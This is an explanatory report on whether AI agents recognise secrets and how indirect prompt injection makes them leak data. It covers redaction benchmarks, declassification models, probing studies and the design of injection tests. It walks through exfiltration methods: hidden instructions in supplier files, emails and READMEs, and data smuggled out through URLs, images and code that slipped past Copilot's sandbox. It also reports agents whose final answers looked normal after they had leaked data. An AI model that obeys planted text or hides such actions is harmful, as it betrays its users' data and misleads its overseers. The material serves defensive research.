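| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 68.2% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
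| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 44.4% |

After masking, more than half of the secrets could usually still be inferred. In one Enron email, a manager recommends an employee for an award. The masked version has no names, but it still describes someone who held the scheduling group together for two months by working seven days a week, so a colleague would immediately know who it was. Rewriting removed more of these clues but also much of the harmless content. GPT-5-mini had the highest security score overall, 80.9%, but kept little more than a third of the content it was allowed to keep.

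Some of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers redacted the texts by hand, one version scored 62.8% for security and 85.2% for utility. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B reached similar security with one rewrite but kept less than 60% of the harmless content. Even the most cautious manual version scored 72.6% for security, which suggests that sensitive and harmless facts are often hard to separate.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in the main results, gave GPT-4.1's single rewrites 68.2% for security. GPT-5 gave the same texts 92.6%, and the small GPT-4.1-nano gave them 43.2%. Stronger judges required more evidence to count something as inferable by a reader. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so it is reasonable to conclude that rewriting hides more than masking does, but not that a particular model hides 80% of secrets.

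The judge is also instructed to count an unstated fact only if it necessarily follows from the text, but a supplier doesn't need that much certainty. The benchmark could count the ceiling as removed even if the redacted memo let a supplier guess it with 90% confidence.

An agent may have to redact before it has seen the whole text. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text a piece at a time, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some passages were sensitive only in light of what came later.

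### Finding officials' advice in public records

Governments already have to redact documents on a large scale. Freedom-of-information laws let citizens request records, but officials may first remove certain material. In the United States, one exemption, the deliberative process privilege, covers opinions and recommendations that officials gave before a decision, so that they can speak frankly.

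Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested whether language models can find such material in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. Legal or technical reviewers in an earlier project had labelled 1,291 of the sentences as deliberative whatever their context. Agencies often can't send unreviewed records to an outside company, so the main test used Qwen3.5 9B, which runs on an ordinary graphics card. Larooij and Graus compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with published results for BERT:

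| Model and method | Deliberative sentences found | Flagged sentences that were deliberative |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, plain question | 45.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and examples | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 80.8% | 55.4% |

Qwen did much better at finding the sentences when it was given five examples of the kind it had previously got wrong and had to consider first whether a decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion. Using more copies of the model to check its answers made the results worse, because the copies overturned many correct flags.

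Larooij and Graus prefer the methods that find the most protected text, because they consider releasing it more harmful than flagging too much. That makes sense if a person checks each flag. But the best Qwen method flagged about 1,900 sentences, and about 870 of these were not deliberative. An agency that automatically removed every flagged sentence would withhold much that the public was entitled to read. BERT still has the better balance if both kinds of error count equally.

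The test also leaves out the rest of the document. The privilege covers only what officials wrote before a decision, and a single sentence often doesn't show whether the decision had already been made. A human reviewer could check the date or read the next page.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Suppose the analyst's agent writes three emails to the supplier in different weeks. The first says the company needs 20,000 components. The second mentions that the project has a budget of €820,000 for them. The third explains, in answer to a question about procedure, that the purchasing office always budgets for the highest price it would accept. None of these facts is restricted, but together they reveal the price ceiling of €41 per component.

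This is the problem of aggregation, which intelligence analysts call the mosaic effect. Bass and colleagues express it as an inequality. One might expect a document's level to equal the highest level among its paragraphs, but that is only a lower bound:

level(document) ≥ max level(paragraph)

The same applies to several documents or emails. A filter that checked each of the three emails separately would pass them all. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this kind of leak the one "least addressed by per-step controls".

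Some recent tests measure aggregation, which the cable studies don't because they grade each document separately. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents 1,000 cases in which an agent can combine harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each hold part of a secret that none of them could reveal alone.

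*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary document work. An agent answers 1,001 chains of questions, most of which require both private company files and web searches. Another language model acts as an observer and sees only the agent's web searches. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020, then finds the figure, 15%, in a private file. It next searches for the year in which Instagram's share of content was 15%. From these three searches, the observer can infer the grocer's growth figure.

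With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the observer recovered private information at least partly in 34.0% of runs. Training the agent to avoid such leaks reduced the rate to 6.5%. These rates don't measure aggregation alone, because a run also counts as a leak if a single search reveals the fact. The company files are synthetic and contain no classified information.

### Evidence from real classified records

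Very little public evidence shows how well AI recognises secrets in real classified settings. The most detailed results come from the US State Department and don't involve an LLM agent. The department has to review old cables because important classified records become public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to withhold them.

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the US State Department trained on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997 and then used on cables from 1998. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. The department treated scores below 0.10 as decisions to release and scores above 0.90 as decisions to withhold, and sent the remaining cables to human reviewers. After a round of checks and retraining, the model made confident predictions for 92% of the cables.

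In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of a sample of the model's releases but only 58.1% of a sample of its decisions to withhold. Stehle and colleagues attribute the low figure to reviewers who had misread the guidance, and say that reinforcing the policy solved the problem. If so, the human decisions were less reliable than the model's, which is a problem for any test that treats human labels as the truth. The department eventually cleared 98% of the cables, so releasing cables at random would have produced about 98% agreement, close to the 99.5% for the model's releases.

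People still checked every decision to withhold and every uncertain case. By June 2024 the system had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). This is good evidence that a supervised model can help review 25-year-old cables, but much weaker evidence that an agent would recognise a current secret just before sending an email.

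Other official accounts contain less detail. In NewsNation's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, says AI quickly scanned files on the Kennedy assassinations for material that should stay classified. The speed of the scan doesn't show how much the tools missed, and outside researchers can't easily measure this. A March 2026 notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees US classification, prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or not accredited to handle it.

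Leaked cables are useful substitutes because their labels are real. But the WikiLeaks collection has no labels above Secret, and a large language model may have been trained on the cables. The labels also record officials' decisions, which may have been wrong, so a model that matched every label would reproduce any overclassification. Lawfare reports that Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, said classified information had grown greatly over 50 years, "whether properly or not".

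In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on DISC, a collection of declassified files that includes documents originally marked Top Secret. Their best model identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. But DISC excludes files with blacked-out passages, the files most likely to contain information that is still secret.

Synthetic policies, like those in RedacBench, can show whether a model follows a rule it has just read, but not whether it would recognise a secret without being told the rule. Officials rely on detailed classification guides to recognise secrets, and Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving models access to such guides as a next step.

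## How does an instruction hidden in a document cause a leak?

An agent that recognises every secret in a folder can still send one to the wrong person if it treats a stranger's instruction as its user's. An indirect injection depends on that mistake, but several ordinary steps must also succeed, and the defender has a chance to stop the attack at each one.

### From the supplier's file to an outside address

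Suppose the supplier wants to know the highest price the company will pay. The supplier adds a hidden request to its offer, asking for this price ceiling to be sent to an address it controls. A person reading the document won't see the request, but a program that extracts the document's text will pick it up. The analyst then asks the agent, as before, to summarise the folder and send the summary to the project team.

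The agent begins by retrieving the file. The supplier didn't have to break in, because the company had invited the offer. Sometimes the user doesn't choose the document. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. The preview includes the page's title and description, so text the user never requested or saw enters the context. A filter could stop the attack at this stage by detecting the hidden passage, and a program that extracted only visible text would leave the passage out. The office could also keep outside files away from the agent, but then the agent couldn't summarise offers, which is much of its job.

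The program next adds the file to the context. Because the program fetched every piece of text, it has the source of each, but the model receives the system prompt, the analyst's request, the memo and the offer as one sequence. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening". A designer could keep the pieces apart by giving the offer to a second model that has no access to the memo and returns only a price and a delivery date. Leaving everything in one context and putting tags around the outside text to mark it as untrusted is easier, but may achieve little. When Lan and colleagues tried this with a small model, the attack succeeded in all 30 runs, just as it had without the tags.

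Then the model treats the planted passage as a request. It could instead have ignored the passage and written the summary, or told the analyst that the offer contained something odd. The model's own resistance affects the outcome only at this stage.

If the model follows the passage, it writes a tool call to send the price ceiling to the supplier. Ordinary tool permissions would allow this, but a separate check could compare the recipient with the analyst's request, which mentioned only the project team. The program could also ask the analyst to approve each message. Lan and colleagues doubt that such approval works on a large scale, because constant requests remove much of the benefit of automation and users often can't judge what they are approving. The analyst would probably notice an email giving the supplier the ceiling, but would find a web request to an unfamiliar address harder to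 judge.

Finally, the program carries out the call and the data leaves. The program could refuse to contact any address not on an approved list, whatever the model wrote. Lan and colleagues also tested such a list. The model tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt. But the attacker's address in that test clearly had no connection to the organisation. A purchasing office that writes to its suppliers every week would probably have this supplier's address on its list.

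The agent also sends the team its summary and tells the analyst that the job is done.

### Why models follow instructions in documents

Models confuse data with instructions partly because they receive both in a single sequence. Chat systems insert markers to show where the user's message or a tool result begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model learns what they mean only through training.

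Training also makes following instructions the normal response. Developers reward a model for carrying out requests, and many legitimate requests involve instructions that somebody else wrote. The analyst might ask the agent to fill in a supplier's registration form according to the notes printed on it, which the agent could not do if it ignored the notes. Whether the agent should follow an instruction therefore depends on what the user wanted. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing an instruction to delete a database, when the user has asked only for a summary.

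The problem is especially hard to avoid when an agent installs software. Most software projects come with a README, a text file that explains what the project does and how to set it up, and an agent can hardly install the software without following it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". They argue that the weakness results from designing models to follow instructions, not from a bug in any one product.

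Lan and colleagues reach a similar view using an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks a program that has more authority than they do into misusing that authority. They add that safety training often focuses on refusing openly harmful requests from users. A planted request can look like a routine part of the job, so a model may comply because that seems helpful. For example, purchasing offices regularly send figures to suppliers, and doing so is not harmful in itself.

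These arguments explain why the weakness is hard to remove, but they don't show that every model will obey every planted instruction. Developers can also reward a model for ignoring instructions in tool results, though how well that works has to be measured. Kao and colleagues go further and say that agents "cannot distinguish" malicious directives from legitimate setup guidance. That may conflate two failures. A model might not represent the difference between instructions and data at all, or it might represent the difference but 

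 have its behavior little affected by it.

### What happens inside the model

Yu and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities by examining and altering the internal states of small open models. They wrote 24 prompts around each of 60 harmless commands, such as a request to add two numbers. In half of the prompts the user wanted the command carried out, and in the other half the command was part of a note that the user wanted summarised. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

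The probe's hardest test paired quotation marks with one kind of prompt during training and with the other kind during evaluation, so a probe that had only learned to detect quotation marks would have failed. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly about 92% of the time for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation was right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. So these models represent whether a command is an instruction or data, at least when the prompt is short and nothing is disguised.

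Yu and colleagues also tested whether changing this representation would change what the model did. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates its internal state. The researchers computed a "role direction", the average difference between the states for instructions and the states for data at a given layer. They took 100 pairs of requests, each with one request that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. They copied the part of the state along the role direction from the weather run into the calculator run and checked whether the model now chose the weather tool.

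Copying only this part never changed the choice of tool at layers 8, 12 and 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, but changed it in 82%, 96% and 98% of pairs at layers 18, 20 and 22. Copying everything except this part changed the choice in only 4% to 7% of pairs. Yu and colleagues use the term "readability-actionability gap" for the finding that a probe can read a command's role at earlier layers than those where editing it strongly affects the choice of tool.

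Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, not injections, so the two runs differed in the tool they needed but not in the role of the command. The edit changed the tool anyway, which suggests that, by the later layers, the "role direction" also carries information about something other than role. Yu and colleagues caution that the experiment measures sensitivity to an edit and does not establish how an unedited model makes the decision.

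Their experiments with real attacks are closer to the case of the supplier's file. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. They first took the model's internal state from a run in which the attack had succeeded and put it into runs in which the model had resisted. This raised the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered the rate to 15.2% in runs where the attack had originally worked.

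They then computed a new direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, and reduced the model's state along it at various points in the text:

| Where the researchers edited the state | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| At the last token before the next action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Across the injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
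| At a random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The models still completed about 95% of their ordinary tasks, so the edit did not work by making them less capable overall. The planted text and the moment just before the agent acts seem to matter much more than most of the other context.

The original role direction was much less useful against these attacks. In a separate set of attacks through simulated Slack messages, the direction computed from successful and failed attacks lowered the success rate from 34.6% to 21.2%, while the role direction left it almost unchanged. A signal that separates instructions from data therefore may not help a defender stop an attack. Directions also worked much less well on sources of text other than the one they were computed for, such as when a direction for Slack messages was applied to the agent's long-term memory. Against attackers who adapted to the defence,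 a fixed edit to Llama made no useful difference, with success rates of 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

The results count against the simplest explanation, that models obey planted text because nothing inside them distinguishes it from the user's request. When the agent reads the supplier's offer, its internal state may well mark the hidden passage as part of a document, and the agent may still write the email. But the results don't establish that a model identifies an instruction as planted and obeys it anyway. The gap is one of order across a network's layers, the clearest evidence for it comes from harmless requests to one model, and all the models in the study had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters.

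### How often it works, and who notices

Success rates vary widely with the task and the set-up. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes attacks that the researchers added to AgentDojo. The attacks targeted personal data that a fictitious bank's agent came across while doing a customer's task. They succeeded about 20% of the time on average across 16 tasks, and about 15% across a set of 48. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack, depending on the model.

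Most of the models withheld passwords even when the attack otherwise worked, but they gave away other personal data. The researchers think safety training is the likely reason. The protection was partial, since models were more likely to disclose a password when the attacker also requested one or two other details. The difference between passwords and other data fits Baek and colleagues' finding that agents handle obvious secrets better than information whose sensitivity depends on context. The purchasing office's price ceiling may therefore be less protected than a password, because a number in a memo isn't obviously secret.

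Tasks that involved extracting data or authorising something were the most vulnerable. The researchers point out that such tasks have much the same structure as the attack. If an agent's job is to find information and send it to someone, a planted request to find one more item and send it to someone else will not stand out. The analyst's request to summarise a folder and email the result is one such task.

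Kao and colleagues studied README files, whose instructions an agent is expected to follow. They collected 500 real READMEs, added instructions to send out private files, and tested a commercial agent that operates a computer. They varied the wording of the instruction, its location (in the README or in a document it linked to) and how technical the requested action was. The highest rate at which data left the machine was 85% of attempts, and the results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. In simulation, models from four families also tended to comply.

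Kao and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people, none of whom detected the planted instructions. The sample is small. If one reviewer in six would normally notice such an instruction, all 15 people would still miss it about 6% of the time. The result doesn't prove that people never notice, but it does make human review look like a poor safeguard, particularly against instructions that resemble ordinary documentation, as these did. People who let an agent install software for them may not read the README at all.

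In an experiment by Lan and colleagues, reading the agent's answer was no better a safeguard. Their test agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, the model that Yu and colleagues studied most closely, and had a secret in its context. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a planted instruction in one of four places, such as its title or description, and the agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect. The attack had a simple version and a more elaborate one, and the researchers ran each of the 16 resulting combinations 30 times. They recorded the requests that reached a server they controlled, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

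Such a request arrived in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The simple version of the attack worked in 97% to 100% of runs, wherever the instruction was placed. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the planted text was the cause. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked like a normal summary of the page, so a check of the answer alone would have found nothing wrong.

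Lan and colleagues describe their success rates as a lower bound, because they used simple attacks and a determined attacker would do better. But they also say that their setup favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal, and the model was small even for its time. It is unclear which effect is larger, so 88.1% is not a good estimate for a current product. The finding about normal-looking answers is more likely to apply to current products, because it depends less on how strong the model is. An agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs, so a model that has followed a planted instruction can still do what its user asked.

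With a stricter system prompt that explicitly ordered the model never to follow instructions from web content, one simple attack still made it send out the secret in 66.7% of runs, down from 100%. Adding the tags as well lowered the rate to 56.7%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

### Flaws in deployed products

Researchers have also found this kind of weakness in products that companies use every day. In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails, chats and files. An attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee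 didn't have to click on anything.

The EchoLeak flaw could expose any data in Microsoft 365 Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison described it as an extended variant of a familiar attack, in which the model writes private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said that no attacker had accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

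The fix did not settle the matter. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, and the team behind the discovery is the one that found EchoLeak, since Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three attacks began with an email the victim never had to open, and that they differed in how the data got out:

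| Outbound channel | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Code that Copilot ran got past the network restrictions on its sandbox (an isolated environment) and contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved a document with a link that contained the data, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed it | 11 November 2026 |
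| Images | Copilot put the data in the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last fix came about three months after the last report. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers don't have to install anything. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

Microsoft had protections against injected instructions, but they failed to block any of the three attacks. Its fixes closed particular channels, as vendors' fixes usually do. Copilot had gained new abilities, such as writing files and running code, and each gave data another way out. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and has an interest in saying so, but three working attacks a year after Microsoft was warned support the claim fairly well.

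Atlassian responded more slowly to a similar report. Its assistant, Rovo, works across the company's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack that could expose tickets, documents and anything else Rovo could reach, including data in other connected services. A user uploads a file containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Following the instruction, Rovo adds the tickets' contents to the address of the attacker's website and opens that address without asking for approval. The site records the full address, including the ticket contents. If the user returns to the conversation later, they see the suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the theft.

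Turning off Rovo's web search didn't stop the attack, because the setting didn't remove the separate tool that opens web pages. PromptArmor also found a second way for data to leak, through images in Rovo's answers.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report but then sent nothing for more than two months, despite several reminders, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its account. Atlassian fixed a different flaw, called RovoBlast, in which a single crafted link could make Rovo send out company data. Mascellino (2026) reported that fix in August in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

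All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, not confirmed thefts. They prove that an attacker could have taken the data, but not how often anyone did. Some assurances that nobody did are stronger than others. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and can search its own records for signs of an attack, whereas Cato can say only that it has not heard of any victims. PromptArmor showed what could happen to a Rovo customer, but Atlassian is much better placed to find out whether it has happened.

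Victims are unlikely to notice the leak, since the answers they receive look normal. A company that suspected an attack would have to look for unusual outgoing requests, and these might not appear in its own logs. In the ReLeak attack that used images, for example, Microsoft's Bing service contacted the attacker's server on the victim's behalf.

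## How are tests of injection and leakage designed?

To measure how often the supplier's hidden request would work, a tester has to build a simulated purchasing office and run the agent in it many times. The tester decides what the supplier can do, what the analyst asks for, what the secret looks like and what counts as a leak. These decisions can change the result as much as replacing the model.

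### Setting up the office

The supplier can write anything in its own offer, but it can't change the analyst's request, the system prompt or the memo. The attacker in *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) has similar powers and can plant text in one tool's data, such as an email or a calendar entry, before the agent starts work.

The tester must also decide what the attacker knows. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this choice on GPT-4o in *AgentDojo*. Their generic attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Adding correct details about the user and the model raised the rate only to 47.7%, but a wrong guess about either cut it to about 23%. A test whose attacker guesses wrong can therefore understate the attack success rate by about half.

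The analyst's task has to give the agent a reason to open the offer, and it determines which tools the agent needs. If the analyst wants only a summary on the screen, the tester could leave out the email tool, which would remove one way for the data to leak. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools that the legitimate task required were also enough to carry out the attack.

Many testers use a canary as the secret, which is a unique made-up string that a program can find easily. Evertz and colleagues used a short code in an entry marked as confidential. A code like this makes scoring simple, but it resembles a password, and models tend to leak passwords less often than figures such as a price ceiling.

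Where the hostile text appears can also affect a test's result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Some of the tests hid instructions in website text and social media profiles, and agents sometimes copied the instructions along with the rest of the content instead of following them. Such a run counts as safe, but it may show only that the attack was unrealistic.

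Tests can give the agent real tools, simulated tools or fake ones that return fixed replies. *INFUSE* (2026) starts every run in a fresh container, an isolated computer environment where the agent's actions have real effects. InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, gives the agent a prepared tool result, so it can't measure whether the agent would have finished the user's task.

A badly designed tool set can cause most of the successful attacks that a test records. Agent Security Bench, another widely used test, added the attacker's tools to those the agent had selected and counted any use of the added tools as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025, *Indirect Prompt Injections*) instead let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

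### Deciding whether an attack worked

The simplest check is a canary match, in which a program searches the agent's outgoing messages for the planted string. Finding the string in an email to the supplier proves a leak, but if the string isn't there, the secret may still have leaked in another form. For example, the agent could write €41 as "forty-one euros", or tell the supplier that the company will pay up to 5% more than last year. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, acknowledge this limit of their own canary test.

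Canary matches can also raise false alarms. Suppose the agent refuses the hidden request and warns the analyst that somebody is trying to obtain the ceiling of €41. A search of every message would find the figure and record a leak, although the analyst was entitled to see it. A false alarm can also occur when the hostile text asks for a particular marker in the answer and the agent quotes the marker while reporting the attempt.

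Another approach is to check the state of the simulated environment. AgentDojo has a small program for each user task and each attacker's goal, which can compare the environment before and after the run, for example to see whether an email was sent. This detects what the agent did, even if the agent reports something different in its final answer. But each program can check only for outcomes its author anticipated. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to send someone a summary of an article, and the check required that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that an agent that sent the right summary and one extra message would fail.

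A strict check can miss attacks in the same way. If the agent sends the ceiling to a mistyped version of the supplier's address, it has obeyed the hidden request and disclosed the secret, but a check for the exact address doesn't count the attack as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a relaxed success rate that counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details.

An LLM judge, a second model that reads the record of the run, can recognise a paraphrase or a failed attempt, but it can also be wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using one partly because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well as the agent. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers. For example,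 some passed an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the reviewers counted as partial compliance.

Judges seem to do better with narrow questions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check exact values such as an amount or a recipient. For free text, a program extracts the relevant field and the judge answers one yes-or-no question about it. Human reviewers agreed with 97.2% of the resulting scores. Baek and colleagues also found high agreement on their factual criteria. The tasks differ, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole improvement.

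Some tests combine scoring methods. INFUSE reports a state check, a judge's verdict and a set of simple rules side by side. Its judge is instructed not to count an agent as compromised just because it noticed or quoted the hostile text. The judge in *LivePI* (2026) receives the full record along with any evidence from programs, and decides separately whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved its goal.

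### Ruling out other explanations

A tester also needs to run each task without the attack. These clean runs show whether the agent can do the task at all, and whether the attacker's outcome sometimes happens anyway. If the agent occasionally tells the supplier the ceiling in an ordinary email, not every leak can be attributed to the hidden request. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure under attack is little evidence of resistance.

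Tests of injection, like tests of leakage, should also measure how useful the agent is. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues divide it into benign utility, the share completed when there is no attack, and utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

*SecOPD* (2026) defines the second term differently, as success on the user's task during an attack, whatever else the agent does. A single run can therefore count towards both utility and ASR. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on AgentDojo tasks and found that the agent achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's in 186 of 2,592 attacked runs.

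Reporting utility, or how many legitimate tasks an agent completes, can change the verdict on a defence. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 in 64 runs, but completed legitimate tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. In Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' tests, agents using the defence with the lowest attack success rate (1.3%) completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for agents without any defence.

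The legitimate task must still be possible to complete after the attack is inserted. In some AgentDojo cases, the hostile text replaced the items and amounts in a bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases and fixed brittle utility checks, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

Shahriyar and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is to change the task itself when altering a document. A note in an invoice that asks the agent to pay somebody else is a valid attack, because the correct payee stays the same. If the tester changes the trusted payee record, the task has changed, and an agent that pays the new payee has done nothing wrong. In a separate set of 64 tasks, they applied a rule that accepts any altered document whose text remains similar enough to the original. By that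 rule, attacks on one model, Mistral 7B, succeeded at least once in every task, but in 38 of the tasks all the successes came from changes to the task itself. The rule also excluded many valid attacks. When the researchers counted all the valid ones, Mistral failed in 48 tasks.

The tester also needs to confirm that the agent read the hostile text. In Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the model saw this text in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs (42%). In the others, the agent never opened the relevant item, so those runs don't test how it would have responded to the text. They are still useful because an agent that opens fewer documents meets fewer attacks, but that is a different kind of safety from ignoring a request it has read.

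### A small test in numbers

Suppose a tester writes 20 tasks for the purchasing office and five goals for the attacker, such as obtaining the price ceiling or the name of a rival bidder. Pairing every task with every goal gives 100 attacked runs, and the tester adds 20 clean runs. Two invented agents produce these results:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in clean runs (benign utility) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
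| Tasks completed in attacked runs | 80 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Tasks completed without the attacker's goal (utility under attack) | 74 of 100 (74%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Attacker's goal achieved (ASR) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Runs in which the agent read the hostile text | 60 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| ASR among those runs | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Judged by ASR alone, agent B is three times as safe. But it completes few tasks and seldom opens the supplier's file, and when it does read the hostile text, it obeys about as often as agent A. (With only 16 such runs, the difference between 20% and 25% means nothing.)

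The tester can also use the clean runs to correct for outcomes that occur without an attack. The tester checks each of the 20 clean runs for all five of the attacker's outcomes, which makes 100 checks. If agent A produced the outcome in two of those checks, the attack accounts for about 10 of the 12 percentage points. All these figures come from a single attempt at each pair, and an attacker who can try repeatedly or revise the attack may do much better.

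### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo's first version worked in much the same way on a larger scale. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals for four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
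|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has 949 pairs, and the added pairs are all in the workspace. Agents had to choose their own tools and sometimes make many calls in a row. This was hard for the models of 2024, which all solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal after accepting it.

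Stronger models have since made the original test less informative, because it can't rank models that all have an attack success rate of zero. In CT0, a model called Alias3-max completed 28 of 32 legitimate AgentDojo tasks and achieved the attacker's goal in none of 64 attacked runs. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks, but researchers often run the ones that came with it. SecOPD's evaluation, for instance, used a fixed attack from the benchmark.

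Fixed attacks become easy to recognise, so a low attack success rate may reflect familiarity with those attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a simple filter in which a second model rewrites each tool result without the suspicious parts. It reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero. When they tried new kinds of attack on the Slack tasks and then let an automated attacker adapt to the filter, 30% of the attacks succeeded.

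In later tests, the legitimate work is less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent must follow harmless instructions it finds along the way, as with the supplier's registration form. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

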